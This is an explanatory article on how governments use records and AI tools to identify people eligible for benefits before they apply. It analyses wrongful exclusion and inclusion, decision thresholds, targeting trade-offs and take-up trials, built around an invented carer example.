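# Wrongful exclusion when AI systems decide in advance who qualifies for public benefits

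## How governments find eligible people before they apply, and how the two errors arise

In proactive matching, a government uses records it already holds, such as tax returns and population registers, to identify people who may qualify for a benefit before they apply. In June 2026, for example, Greece paid families under an income limit €150 for each dependent child without requiring an application. The tax authority worked from its own assessments and paid into the bank account each family had registered with it, according to Madata.GR's *Έκτακτο επίδομα παιδιού 150 ευρώ* (2026). To Vima reported that the authorities expected about 975,000 households to qualify, roughly 80% of families with children. The first round went to 947,609 beneficiaries, according to Euro2day's *150-euro allowance per child*. The difference between these figures does not measure how many families the system missed,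 because the first is a forecast and parents of children born from 2025 onwards were due a separate payment by the end of August.

A system like this can make two kinds of mistake. A false exclusion occurs when the system does not select someone who qualifies for a benefit, or when an agency refuses or removes them. A false inclusion occurs when the system selects or pays someone who does not qualify. Later checks can find wrongly paid families because the agency has their names. A family that the system passes over is on no list and may not know the benefit exists.

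### Why people go without benefits they qualify for

Most programmes still require people to claim, and many who qualify never do. Non-take-up means that people who qualify for a benefit don't receive it. *Unclaimed Support* (2026), a British working paper, defines it as a failure to claim but measures it by whether people report getting the money, so its measure would also include claimants whom officials wrongly refused. Frey's OECD chapter, *Modernising access to social protection for the challenges ahead*, reports that about 34% of households in France eligible for the national minimum income go without it in any given quarter.

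The usual explanation is administrative burden: the time, knowledge, paperwork and stress that claiming a benefit demands. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides it into three kinds of cost. Learning costs come from finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to enrol. Compliance costs are the forms, documents and renewals. According to research reported in the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*, one in three people who apply for SNAP, the main American food aid programme, fail because they do not get through the process, not because they are ineligible. Psychological costs are stigma, stress and the loss of control over one's own affairs. In a survey that Moynihan and colleagues cite, 27% of people who probably qualified for food stamps (SNAP's old name) but did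 not get them said they would not apply. Many disliked the idea of depending on handouts, or of other shoppers seeing them pay with the stamps.

How much each barrier reduces take-up is hard to establish. *Income-related benefits*, the British government's take-up statistics, lists lack of awareness as one possible reason people don't claim, but notes that the model behind the figures has no data on reasons.

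Some of the burden has a purpose, because means-tested programmes have to tell poor applicants from better-off ones and use forms to do so. Moynihan and colleagues contrast the low take-up of these programmes with the near-100% take-up of universal programmes such as Social Security, the American state pension. They also argue that politicians often deliberately set the level of burden through details that few voters notice. Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, stress that the people with the greatest needs may struggle most to overcome the burden.

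Proactive matching appeals to governments because it moves the work of establishing eligibility from the claimant to the state. The agency looks up a parent's income and children, so the parent doesn't have to find out about the benefit or prove that they qualify. Frey considers automatic enrolment exceptionally promising for that reason, though so far countries use it only for benefits with very simple conditions, such as the birth of a child in Estonia, Norway and the Slovak Republic.

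However, the relief goes to people whom the records describe well. Frey names homeless people, non-citizens and workers who file no income tax as the groups least connected to state institutions. These groups are already the least likely to take up benefits, even when someone prompts them. A government can also choose whose burdens to lift. In the opinion piece *Automating the Bribe State*, Moynihan and Herd (2026) accuse the Trump administration of automating payments for some families while adding burdens for the most vulnerable.

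### From a record to a payment

In this invented example, a benefit pays €40 a week to anyone who looks after a child and currently earns less than €18,000 a year. Joan Pettit works part-time in a school kitchen, earns €14,000 a year and is bringing up her grandson, Leo. She qualifies for the benefit but has never heard of it.

The agency first collects tax returns, the population register, school rolls and lists of people on other benefits. If the kitchen paid Joan in cash and she filed no tax return, the agency would have no income to test and would miss her at this stage. Canada has this problem on a larger scale. Frey reports difficulty in getting Indigenous populations into the linked databases used to determine benefit eligibility.

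The next step is record linkage, which means deciding whether entries in two databases refer to the same person or household. Where every database uses the same personal identification number, this is mostly a lookup. Elsewhere, software has to compare names, birth dates and addresses, and someone has to decide how close a match must be to count. Joan pays tax as Joan Pettit, but Leo's school lists her as Mrs J. Brandt, her name from a marriage that ended long ago. The software does not link the two records, so she appears to the agency to live alone.

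Legal requirements, like spelling differences, can prevent records from being linked. In Catalonia, municipalities check whether households behind on their energy bills have a right to a basic supply. The system that gathers the evidence can fetch other family members' incomes from the tax agency only with their explicit consent, according to the OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security*.

Even if Joan's records are linked correctly, the income figure they provide may be out of date. She worked full time until last autumn and her latest return shows €21,000, so she appears to earn too much. Her benefit depends on current income, so this is a false exclusion. A harsh rule can also leave someone without support, even when the data is right for that rule. The Greek payment was based on income for the 2024 tax year, taken from tax data as of 29 May 2026, according to Euro2day's *Who is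 entitled to the €150 emergency child benefit*. A parent who lost a good job in 2025 could therefore get nothing, but this would not be a false exclusion because the scheme's own conditions specified 2024 income.

The system then applies its test. In the simplest case, the test is the law rewritten as code, and the rewriting can introduce errors. If the statute covers anyone who looks after a child but a programmer working from a summary types "parent", the system excludes Joan and every other grandparent, aunt and foster carer who should qualify. False exclusions that share one cause, and so repeatedly affect the same kind of person, are called systematic exclusion.

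Norway narrowed its test on purpose. Since 1998 its welfare agency, NAV, has awarded child benefit to parents of newborns straight from the national resident register. Larsson and Haldar (2021), in *Can Computers Automate Welfare?*, list the families that the system skips, among them:

- families where the mother is not on the register as living in Norway
- children born abroad, or older than six months when the entitlement starts
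- foster parents, and single parents who may be due a higher rate
- families where the father has received child benefit for other children

The register holds the necessary data in most of these cases, but NAV requires a manual application because the risk of paying the wrong person is higher. The law has barely changed since, but more foreign workers have arrived, and the automatic route now covers a smaller share of eligible families. In 2019 it identified 36,583 recipients, while another 16,840, or 31.5% of the total, got the benefit only after applying by hand.

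Other systems produce a score instead of a yes or no, and select people who score above a threshold set by the agency. If Joan scores 0.62 and the threshold is 0.70, the system does not select her. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would select her, along with some people who do not qualify.

Last, the money or the letter has to arrive, because a household that the system selects but never reaches is as badly off as one it overlooks. Joan may have moved, or may have no bank account on file. The Greek payment could reach only families who had registered an account number.

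Small losses add up along this chain, because an eligible person can be missed for any of six reasons: no record, failed linkage, stale data, a miscoded rule, a high threshold or failed delivery. If each step loses 5% of the eligible people who reach it, independently of the others, then 0.95⁶, or about 74%, are paid and roughly a quarter are not. Real losses are unlikely to be independent. Someone who moves often may well have a mismatched address, an old income figure and a letter that goes astray. Such overlap lowers the total number of people excluded and concentrates the failures on the same people.

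### What the agency does with a match

An agency that has found Joan can pay her automatically, send her an offer with the form already filled in, or invite her to apply. It can also send a caseworker, as South Korea does with households whose records suggest a crisis, or do nothing. Benefits in the Future's *Automating Benefits* describes a British trial of automatic payments and staff visits. Between November 2010 and March 2011, the Department for Work and Pensions paid 2,000 people their estimated Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners, without waiting for a claim. It also sent staff to visit a comparison group of similar size and help them apply.

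The harm each error does depends on whether the government invites people to apply or pays them without an application. A mistaken invitation wastes postage and perhaps a few hours of the recipient's time, while a mistaken payment leaves someone who never asked for the money having to report and repay it. NAV guards against mistaken payments by notifying parents before the first payment, which gives them time to object, and by having caseworkers check new cases for irregularities.

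The harm to an eligible person the system misses depends mostly on whether she can still apply herself. If she can, and the agency was only sending invitations, her position hasn't changed, and she is still uninformed and facing the same forms. If only people on the agency's list can receive the benefit, she loses all of it. Norway's child benefit falls between these cases, because families the system skips keep their right to it, but Larsson and Haldar report that they wait longer and often have to apply several times to prove their case. Being able to apply also helps only people who know they need to, and a parent who has heard that the benefit comes automatically could reasonably take silence for a refusal.

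### Counting the two errors

Suppose Joan's town has 1,000 households, of which 200 qualify for the benefit, and the system selects 180.

| | Qualify | Do not qualify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selected** | 150 (correct) | 30 (false inclusions) | 180 |
| **Not selected** | 50 (false exclusions) | 770 (correct) | 820 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The exclusion rate is false exclusions divided by all households that qualify, here 50/200, or 25%. The inclusion rate is false inclusions divided by all households the system selects, here 30/180, or about 17%. Because the denominators differ, the two percentages cannot be compared directly. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for either rate. This system is right about 920 of 1,000 households, or 92%, but a system that selected nobody would still be 80% accurate while excluding every household that qualifies.

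If a lower threshold selects 240 households, of which 180 qualify, the exclusion rate falls to 20/200, or 10%, and the inclusion rate rises to 60/240, or 25%.

An agency can estimate its inclusion rate by checking the households it selected. The exclusion rate is much harder to estimate because, in the first version, the 50 missed households are among 820 that nobody has assessed. Norway's 31.5%, for example, counts parents who were approved manually but leaves out any who never applied, so the automatic route misses at least that share.

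An average exclusion rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose the carer is not a parent in 60 of the 200 qualifying households, and 40 of the 50 missed households are among those 60. The exclusion rate is then 67% for carers like Joan and 7% for parents, while the town-wide rate is still 25%.

### Programmes that must pay everyone, and programmes that run out

An entitlement programme, such as Norwegian child benefit, must pay everyone who meets the legal conditions. Paying an ineligible family costs the treasury money but does not reduce what eligible families receive, and the agency can in principle use better records to reduce both wrongful payments and wrongful exclusions at the same time.

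A quota programme has a fixed budget and gives benefits only to the highest-ranked people. Frey points to means-tested social housing and childcare schemes where people who meet every condition are still put on a waiting list. In these programmes, each place given to a household that does not qualify excludes one that does. With 100 places and 200 qualifying households, even a perfect ranking leaves out 100, an exclusion rate of 50%. If 20 of the places go to households that do not qualify, the number of qualifying households left out rises to 120. A household that wins a place on appeal displaces another unless the budget grows.

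### Fixed rules, predictive models and language models

A fixed-rule system checks conditions that someone has written down, and the same inputs always give the same result. The Catalan energy check works this way. The OECD classes it as AI under a broad definition, though many programmers would call it software. People can inspect its rules, so someone it turns down can in principle find out which condition they failed. Rules that people can inspect can still do great damage. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used no AI, raised false debts against benefit recipients by averaging their annual income.

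A predictive model learns patterns from past cases and estimates how likely something is. *AI and the future of social protection in OECD countries* (OECD, 2025) reports that researchers and local government in Los Angeles use one to find residents at the highest risk of becoming homeless for the first time. Where nobody records income, poorer countries often rely on a proxy means test, which estimates a household's poverty from observable traits such as housing and assets. Prediction can fail in a way that fixed rules do not, because a model trained on past recipients learns who claimed benefits rather than who qualified. It can therefore underestimate the need of a group that rarely got through the paperwork. The OECD's *Using AI to manage minimum income benefits and unemployment assistance* warns of systematically biased eligibility assessments.

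Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and handle documents. Benefit offices mostly use them to help claimants and staff, and they do not select anyone. They can still exclude people, because someone whom a chatbot wrongly tells that she earns too much will probably not apply.

The OECD found that, as of mid-2025, governments used AI in social protection mainly for chatbots, back-office processing and fraud detection, the area in which the Dutch childcare benefits scandal arose. Using AI to reach people who miss out on benefits was still uncommon. Governments look for eligible people largely by linking records and using simpler analysis. Islington Council in London, for instance, combines its housing benefit and council tax support records in a dashboard to find households likely to be missing out (The Productivity Institute, 2026).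 Local authorities in Wales have also piloted data-led work on take-up, which the Welsh Government examined in its *Review of the Local Authority Data-Led Benefit Take-Up Pilot in Wales* (2026).

American states are starting to use AI closer to the eligibility decision. Florida's lawmakers included a system to check SNAP eligibility in the state's 2027 budget, and New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people start unemployment claims, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, from June 2026. SNAP and Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, will check eligibility more often from 2027, and states are giving some of that work to AI. Eligible people can already be excluded for reporting slightly different incomes on two applications. Amanda Renteria, who runs the non-profit Code for America, told Axios that states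 should try such systems in small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility. That would catch a system that wrongly removes many people at once, but it would not help eligible people who were never enrolled, such as Joan.

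## What decision theory and welfare economics say about trading one error for the other

A threshold implies a relative weight for the two errors, even if the agency that set it never considered one. In the invented example, Joan Pettit scored 0.62 in a system that selected people above 0.70. Whether 0.70 is a sensible threshold depends on how bad it is to miss her compared with paying someone who doesn't qualify.

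### The basic rule

Let a false exclusion cost E and a false inclusion cost I, in any common unit. Let p be a calibrated score, meaning that of all the people who score 0.3, three in ten really do qualify. If the agency pays someone with score p, there is a chance of 1 − p that the payment is a mistake, so the expected cost is (1 − p)I. If it leaves them alone, the expected cost is pE. Paying is the better choice when

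(1 − p)I < pE, which rearranges to p > I/(I + E).

If missing an eligible person is five times as bad as paying an ineligible one (E = 5, I = 1), the agency should pay anyone whose probability of being eligible is above the threshold of 1/6. This includes many people who probably don't qualify. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a parallel example in which a bank can sensibly refuse a large card transaction that is most likely legitimate, because fraud would cost it much more than annoying a customer.

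The rule also lets us infer from a threshold how the two errors are weighted. A threshold of 0.70 is right only if a wrong payment is about 2.3 times as bad as leaving Joan without the money, which few officials would say openly. Standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy and, as Elkan notes, implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. An agency that keeps this default is treating the two errors as equally bad.

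The costs also need a common baseline. Elkan found that the cost table for a well-known set of German loan data broke this rule by counting some missed gains as losses. A benefit agency would make a similar mistake if it counted each correct refusal as a saving and each wrong payment as a loss, because it would be counting the same money twice. In the example, this would raise I to 2 and the threshold from 1/6 to 2/7.

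Scores can also lose their calibration. Suppose an agency calibrated its scores when 20% of households qualified, and a factory closure has since raised the share to 40%. If eligible and ineligible households otherwise look the same in the records as before, a household that scores 0.15 now has a 0.32 chance of qualifying. The system doesn't pay that household, although its actual chance of qualifying is high enough for payment under the rule.

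### A third choice: asking

The agency can also write to, phone or visit people, at a cost of k per person. Doctors have a similar option when they can test a patient before deciding on treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, derives two thresholds for this choice. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between.

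If asking a person always establishes whether they qualify, it costs k whatever their score p. Leaving them alone has an expected loss of pE, so asking is better when p > k/E. Paying them outright has an expected loss of (1 − p)I, so asking is better when p < 1 − k/I. With k = 0.25 and the same E and I as before, the agency should ask everyone whose score is between 0.05 and 0.75.

But many people don't answer. Suppose that a share r of eligible people reply and the agency doesn't pay anyone who doesn't reply. The expected loss from asking is now k + (1 − r)pE, because the eligible people who don't reply go without. Asking is better than leaving people alone when p > k/(rE), and better than paying them without asking when p < (I − k)/(I + (1 − r)E).

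| Eligible people who answer | Leave alone | Ask | Pay without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.75 | above 0.75 |
| 80% | below 0.06 | 0.06 to 0.38 | above 0.38 |
| 50% | below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.21 | above 0.21 |
| 30% or fewer | below 0.17 | never | above 0.17 |

The upper limit moves much more than the lower one. Someone with an even chance of qualifying should get a letter if everyone answers letters, but a payment if only half do. At a 30% response rate, the range for asking disappears and the agency is back to the basic rule. *Take-up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2018) reports a Pennsylvania trial in which about 30% of older people called after a letter told them they probably qualified for SNAP. The costs in the table are invented, so the match is a coincidence, but the trial suggests that real response rates can be low enough to determine whether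 an agency should send a letter or a payment.

Much of this follows from treating silence as a no. NAV does the reverse with Norwegian child benefit, paying parents unless they object. If eligible and ineligible people are equally likely to stay silent, silence carries no information, and the agency should treat a silent person as it would have before writing to them. Here that means paying anyone whose probability of being eligible is above 1/6. If eligible people are more likely to answer, as they might be with money to gain, silence is some evidence that a person is ineligible, and the agency should require a higher initial probability before paying.

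Sometimes the agency can't pay without a reply. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo point out that records collected for other purposes don't establish eligibility for SNAP or Medicaid. The agency then only has to decide whether to send a letter, which is worth doing whenever p > k/(rE).

The model may also understate how useful it is to ask applicants for information. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* argues that the medical version leads to too little testing because it treats every test as a fixed yes or no. Many tests give a reading on a scale, and how strictly a doctor should interpret it depends on how likely the disease was before the test. A benefit office could similarly accept a ticked box from someone with a 0.7 probability of qualifying and ask for payslips from someone with a 0.1 probability, which would make asking worthwhile for more people.

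### How a calibrated score can exclude a whole group

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 120 qualify. The first group has full records, so the system can distinguish fairly well between those who qualify and those who don't. The second has thin records, perhaps because its members work for cash or arrived recently. Those records don't distinguish one member from another, so the system gives each of them the group's base rate, 0.12, as their probability of qualifying.

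| | Full records | Thin records |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores** | 150 people at 0.72, 850 at about 0.01 | 1,000 people at 0.12 |
| **Paid, at a threshold of 1/6** | 150 | 0 |
| **Eligible people missed** | 12 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

Both groups have calibrated scores, the same threshold and the same level of need, but the exclusion rate is 10% in one and 100% in the other. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (Garg, Kim and Reingold, 2019) gives an extreme version with loans. A lender accepts applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 0.7. It gives everyone in one group a score of 0.5, so it rejects the entire group, though half would have repaid.

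*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that a bank could deliberately discriminate while using perfectly calibrated scores. If black applicants live mostly in postcodes with high default rates, the bank can score everyone by postcode alone, ignore its other data about them, and turn down nearly all black applicants. The same thing can happen by accident when a system leaves out informative data. An agency that audited only for calibration would pass such a system.

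Lowering the threshold for the second group is a poor remedy. It would mean paying all 1,000 people, 880 of them wrongly. If each wrongful payment counts as a loss of 1 and each missed eligible person as a loss of 5, the total is 880, compared with 600 for missing all 120 eligible people. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* also warns against using separate thresholds to equalise error rates, which can leave both groups worse off. Error rates usually differ when groups have different base rates, even if the information on both is good. In this example the base rates are equal, so the whole gap in error rates comes from the records.

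Garg and colleagues therefore argue for better information. They prove that if a calibrated score gains information without losing any it had, then for any given number of people selected, it selects at least as many eligible people as before and no more ineligible people.

A decision-maker can ask applicants for more information before choosing among them. *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a lender with $2,000, enough for five loans of $400. Five applicants have good credit histories, and a loan to each is worth $750 to society. Eight have no history, and a loan to any of them is equally likely to be worth $1,000 or nothing, for an average of $500. Without checks, the lender picks the first five, for a total of $3,750. If it instead spends $400 checking all eight at $50 each, it can expect to find four good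 applicants and lend the remaining $1,600 to them, for a total of $4,000, with no loans going to the applicants with good histories. Cai and colleagues suggest the same approach for government subsidies in countries where household wealth is hard to verify.

The model assumes that a check always produces an answer. In the thin-records group, asking all 1,000 people leads to a loss of 250 if everyone replies, compared with 600 if they are left alone. The loss rises to 550 if half the eligible people reply, and to 670 if 30% do, which is worse than not asking. People with thin records are often the least likely to respond, so an agency that used an average response rate could easily overestimate how much a letter would help them, and they may need a visit.

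### What sets the two costs

The values 5 and 1 are placeholders. Economists usually assume that money is worth more to poorer people. Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, use a standard formula in which a parameter, ρ, sets how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. They tried three values. At ρ = 1, a small sum does twice as much good for one household as for another living on twice as much. At ρ = 3, their main setting, it does eight times as much good, and at ρ = 5 it does 32 times as much. Household data can't determine which value to use, because ρ expresses how much priority a government wants to give the poor.

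The harm from an error also varies from person to person. Hanna and Olken point out that a payment to someone above the poverty line still does some good. A family €10 over Joan's income limit would benefit about as much from €40 as a family €10 under it, so paying the first by mistake wastes very little. Excluding someone with no income is far worse than excluding someone just under the limit, so using a single E for everybody understates the harm of excluding the poorest.

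The reason someone hasn't claimed also matters. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo reason that if people judge correctly whether applying is worth their while, those who apply only because of a letter were nearly indifferent and gain almost nothing, while the government pays to process their forms and then pays the benefit. If people underestimate what they would get, these applicants gain more, and the gain grows with the size of the mistake. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's trial suggested that people do underestimate it. E is therefore small for a pensioner who read the leaflet and decided that applying wasn't worth it, and large for Joan, who has never heard of the benefit.

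Recovering a wrong payment takes money from someone who may have spent it in good faith, a harm that an agency may overlook. Suppose the resulting debt raises I from 1 to 3. The threshold for paying then rises from 1/6 to 3/8, and if everyone answers, asking is the best choice up to 0.92. An agency that writes off honest overpayments keeps I low and can pay on weaker evidence. Back payment similarly lowers E, since a person who later gets every missed week has lost only the use of the money in the meantime, but people who never find out that the system missed them get no back payment.

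The effect of errors on public support is harder to express as a loss per person. Hanna and Olken cite the argument that voters back bigger budgets when more of them receive something. If so, some false inclusions could leave the poor better off. But a scandal over payments to ineligible people could hurt everyone in the scheme. These effects depend on the whole scheme, so a government can consider them when it designs a benefit but can't sensibly build them into one household's score.

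### Targeted and universal payments

*Two errors of targeting* (Cornia and Stewart, 1993) uses evidence from food programmes in nine countries to analyse how the two errors relate when governments try to direct spending to the poor. It describes wrongful inclusion as excess coverage and wrongful exclusion as a failure of the programme's main purpose, which implies that exclusion is the worse error.

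Governments accept some of both errors because concentrating money on fewer people makes each payment larger. George Akerlof made the classic case for this in a 1978 paper, reprinted as *The economics of “tagging” as applied to the optimal income tax* (2009). A tag is a visible trait that tends to go with need, such as old age or disability. Suppose a town has 1,000 households, 200 of them poor, and €10,000 a week to give away. Shared equally, that comes to €10 each. If 120 poor households and 30 that are not poor carry some tag, paying only those 150 gives them about €67 each, but the other 80 poor households get nothing. A negative income tax, which tops up low incomes without using tags, treats people on similar incomes alike. Akerlof's summary lists this among its virtues, and tagging gives it up.

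Tidy records work as a tag in proactive matching, although nobody chose them for that purpose, and people who have them probably tend to be less in need.

Hanna and Olken estimated the trade-off using household surveys from Indonesia and Peru, where about a third of people in one sample and 28% in the other counted as poor. They predicted each household's consumption from its assets, as a proxy means test does, and compared programmes that divided the same budget among more or fewer people. To reach 80% of the poor, a government would have to pay between 22% and 31% of people who were not poor, so more than a third of recipients would be ineligible.

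The programme that did the most good by their formula was much narrower. In Indonesia it paid about 19% of people and missed 58.2% of the poor, and in Peru it paid 18% and missed 52.4%. They measure inclusion errors as the share of non-poor people who were paid, which was 7.4% in Indonesia and 6.4% in Peru. In both countries, about 26% of the people paid were not poor.

The programme comes out best even though it misses more than half of the people it is meant for, because the budget is fixed and every extra recipient shrinks everyone else's payment. With ρ = 3, larger payments to the very poor raise welfare more than smaller payments spread widely. The result therefore applies to quota programmes, not entitlement programmes.

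There are reasons for doubt even for quotas. The simulation uses a single survey and ignores people who don't take up the benefit. Hanna and Olken expect real errors to be larger because governments update their data only every few years, while people move in and out of poverty. They also found that narrow targeting treats similar households differently. In programmes of middling breadth, a household's result differed from that of others at its income level about 20% of the time in Peru and 30% in Indonesia. Universal payments would save little on administration, since targeting cost only 0.8% of the annual transfer budget in Indonesia and 1.7% in Peru. Corruption might be a stronger argument for them. *Bribes, Bureaucracy and the Case for a Universal Basic Income* (Batabyal, 2026), an opinion piece replying to Hanna and Olken, argues that universal payments may work better in India because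 they leave officials no list on which to sell places.

### Using burden as a filter

Automatic payment removes paperwork, and some economists have argued that paperwork can be useful. Nichols and Zeckhauser's *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982) set out how a government might use such restrictions to direct help to the right people. Economists call a burden imposed for this purpose an ordeal. Eyal and Herlitz, who examine the ethics of ordeals, give an example in which a benefit is worth 100 units of wellbeing to one person and 10 to another. A queue or a form that reduces each person's wellbeing by 11 units deters only the second, so the benefit goes to the person who gains more from it, and no official has to judge who is needier.

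The example assumes that the ordeal burdens both people equally. If the first person is ill or can't read the form, her burden might be 101. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* (Hanna, Alatas and colleagues, 2012) shows that theory alone can't settle whether an ordeal deters richer or poorer people more, because richer people lose more earnings by spending time applying, but poorer people may lose more wellbeing. The paper's field trial in Indonesia favoured a mild ordeal. Hanna and Olken report that an application taking about three hours produced recipients about 20% poorer than automatic enrolment did, with the same asset test. When Finkelstein and Notowidigdo made applying easier in Pennsylvania, the people who responded were less needy than those who applied unprompted.

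Neither result means that forms are good for the poor. In Indonesia, most of the gain came from better-off households not applying, which reduces false inclusions when an asset test makes many mistakes and most people are not poor. If tax records already show who earns too much, requiring a form reduces false inclusions much less. Applications also let households that officials didn't know about come forward, and an automatic system can keep that advantage by accepting applications too.

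Kleven and Kopczuk (2011) treat complexity as a by-product of more careful screening. A longer form helps the agency tell who qualifies but discourages some eligible people from applying, so a stricter check can reduce wrong decisions and still leave more eligible people without benefits. In the asking model, a stricter check gives the agency more reliable answers but lowers the response rate, which is likely to be a bad trade because half of eligible people already don't respond.

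### Better predictions or more capacity

An agency with spare money could improve its predictive model or hire people to contact more households. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares these options. It considers an office that wants to find the worst-off share β of a population and can screen a share α, starting with those its predictive model ranks as worst off. The paper measures prediction quality by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains, and success by the share of the worst-off whom the office screens, which is one minus the exclusion rate.

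Suppose an office wants to find the worst-off 20% of people and can screen 20%, using a model that explains a quarter of the variation in outcomes (an R² of 0.25). If outcomes and errors follow bell curves, their formula implies that the office will find about 44% of the worst-off group. Raising R² to 0.45, a very large improvement for a model of this kind, increases that share to about 54%. Keeping the original model but doubling screening capacity to 40% increases it to about 69%.

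Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call the gain from expanding capacity divided by the gain from improving the model the prediction-access ratio. Here it is about 2.4, so the office should expand capacity unless doing so costs more than 2.4 times as much as the better model. They prove that for small, equal increases in capacity and predictive accuracy, the ratio is at least one across the range where most such programmes operate. It becomes very large when an office can screen only a tiny part of the group it wants to find. Improving the model brings the larger gain when the model explains almost nothing or is already close to perfect.

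They checked this on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. About 15% of the jobseekers' spells out of work lasted more than a year. The model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. Screening 10% of jobseekers found 28% of those at risk, and screening 25% found 56%. To find 75%, the office would have to screen about 40%. A much simpler model that fits on a sheet of paper lowered the success rate by only 1% to 8%, which an office could make up for with some extra screening. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) studies the same allocation problem with a larger set of German records, again for a hypothetical system.

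The result depends on the assumption that false positives do no harm. That is reasonable when screening means a talk with a caseworker, and fairly reasonable when it means a letter, but it fails for automatic payments that people may have to repay. The comparison also covers only improvements that make the model evenly better for everyone, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues leave uneven improvements to future work. Better data on people with thin records, for example, could find many eligible people while barely changing R², because the group is small. Extra capacity might do little for these people if the office works further down the same ranking and still doesn't reach them.

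### Whether a right can have a price

A lawyer could object to trading one error for the other at all. In an entitlement programme, the state owes the money to everyone who meets the conditions, whatever score the system gives them, and a debtor doesn't get to weigh the creditor's loss against its own convenience.

A right is a reason to decide each case on its facts, and no values of E and I can represent that. Making E very large doesn't capture the objection, because as E grows without limit, I/(I + E) approaches zero and the agency would pay everyone under the basic rule, including people with no right to the benefit.

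The best reply is that the statute still determines who is entitled when an agency uses a threshold to decide whom to contact or check first. An office with only 5,000 letters to send about child benefit has to rank people somehow, and weighing the two errors is a better way to do it than most. Joan's low score may mean that she gets no letter this spring, but the agency can't use it as a reason to turn her down if she applies.

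The reply works only if people outside the list can still claim and the agency pays them from the date they first qualified. Otherwise the threshold deprives them of money they are legally owed. Using scores to choose whom to check raises the same problem if the agency withholds payment during the check, because a probability can then leave an entitled person without income for weeks.

An office that ranks the same people on the same records every year will pass over the same people each time, so a delay that was defensible once becomes permanent for anyone with sparse records. Cai and colleagues show how to guarantee a minimum for a group, and an office could do this by reserving some of its letters and visits for people it knows little about. In a quota programme, where nobody has a right to a place, the case for such a reserve has to rest on fairness.

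## Why eligible people go without benefits: survey estimates and field trials

A take-up rate is the share of eligible people who receive a benefit. Calculating it requires knowing how many people qualify, which governments rarely do. Researchers usually estimate that number by applying a programme's rules to the incomes and family details reported in a household survey. They then compare the estimate with the number of people who report getting the benefit, or with the agency's payment records.

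### How reliable the estimates are

Surveys can underestimate take-up because people often don't report their benefits. Kleinman (2026), in *Transaction Costs and the Take-up of Social Safety Net Programs*, cites a finding that 35% of SNAP recipients in the American Community Survey, a large census survey, fail to report it. If 800 of 1,000 eligible people get a benefit and 35% of them don't report it, only 520 will be counted as recipients, and take-up will appear to be 52% instead of 80%.

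Payment records avoid this problem, but they don't show who else was eligible. Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues (2022), in *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?*, estimated which Californians on food aid could claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up low earnings through the tax system. They had to assume that each food aid case was also a tax household, that nobody had self-employment income, and that earnings in the last quarter of the year would equal the average of the first three. A self-employed parent who cleans houses doesn't fit the second assumption, so the estimate may be wrong about whether she qualifies.

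Official records can also differ. In *Targeting, Screening, and Retention*, Unrath (2024) found that California's state files list nearly 100,000 more SNAP recipients a month than the federal count, partly because the state files include a separate state program for immigrants.

The published rates are therefore rough. Unrath cites a 2018 estimate that about one in six people eligible for SNAP don't get it. Take-up is much lower in some groups. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo report that in 2012 only 42% of eligible older people received SNAP, compared with 83% of all eligible people. RAND's *What States Can Do to Boost College Student Participation* (2026) puts take-up at 36.6% among Colorado students who probably qualify, though the rules for students are complex and some of them may not be eligible.

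The IRS estimates that one in five eligible households don't claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). Among those with the lowest incomes, it may be one in two, according to research that Linos and colleagues cite. Frey's figure for non-take-up of the French minimum income is 34%, between these two estimates.

Surveys also offer some evidence on why people don't claim. In a 2004 survey cited by Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, about half of the people who probably qualified for SNAP but didn't get it didn't know they were eligible. An older survey, cited by Linos and colleagues, found that a third of families on food stamps had never heard of the EITC. But people who learn that they qualify may still not apply, so to find out how much awareness matters, researchers have to tell some people that they qualify and not tell others.

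### Telling people that they qualify, and helping them apply

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo tested the effects of information and help with applying separately in Pennsylvania. Benefits Data Trust, a non-profit, used state records to find people aged 60 or over who had Medicaid but not SNAP and probably qualified for it. The researchers randomly divided about 30,000 of them into three equal groups. The first got nothing. The second got a letter and a reminder postcard from the head of the state's Department of Human Services, with the department's phone number. The third got almost the same letter, but with a number for Benefits Data Trust, whose staff estimated the caller's benefit, filled in the form, helped collect documents and dealt with the department's follow-up questions.

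Nine months later, 6% of the people who got no letter had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only the letter and 18% of those who could also get help. People were about equally likely to phone whichever letter they got, but the help led more callers to apply. About three-quarters of applications succeeded in every group.

The letter alone cost about $20 for each extra person enrolled, and the letter with help cost about $60. The $60 average understates the cost of the help itself, which brought in seven more people per hundred at roughly $90 each. That is still little compared with the average SNAP benefit for older people, about $1,500 a year.

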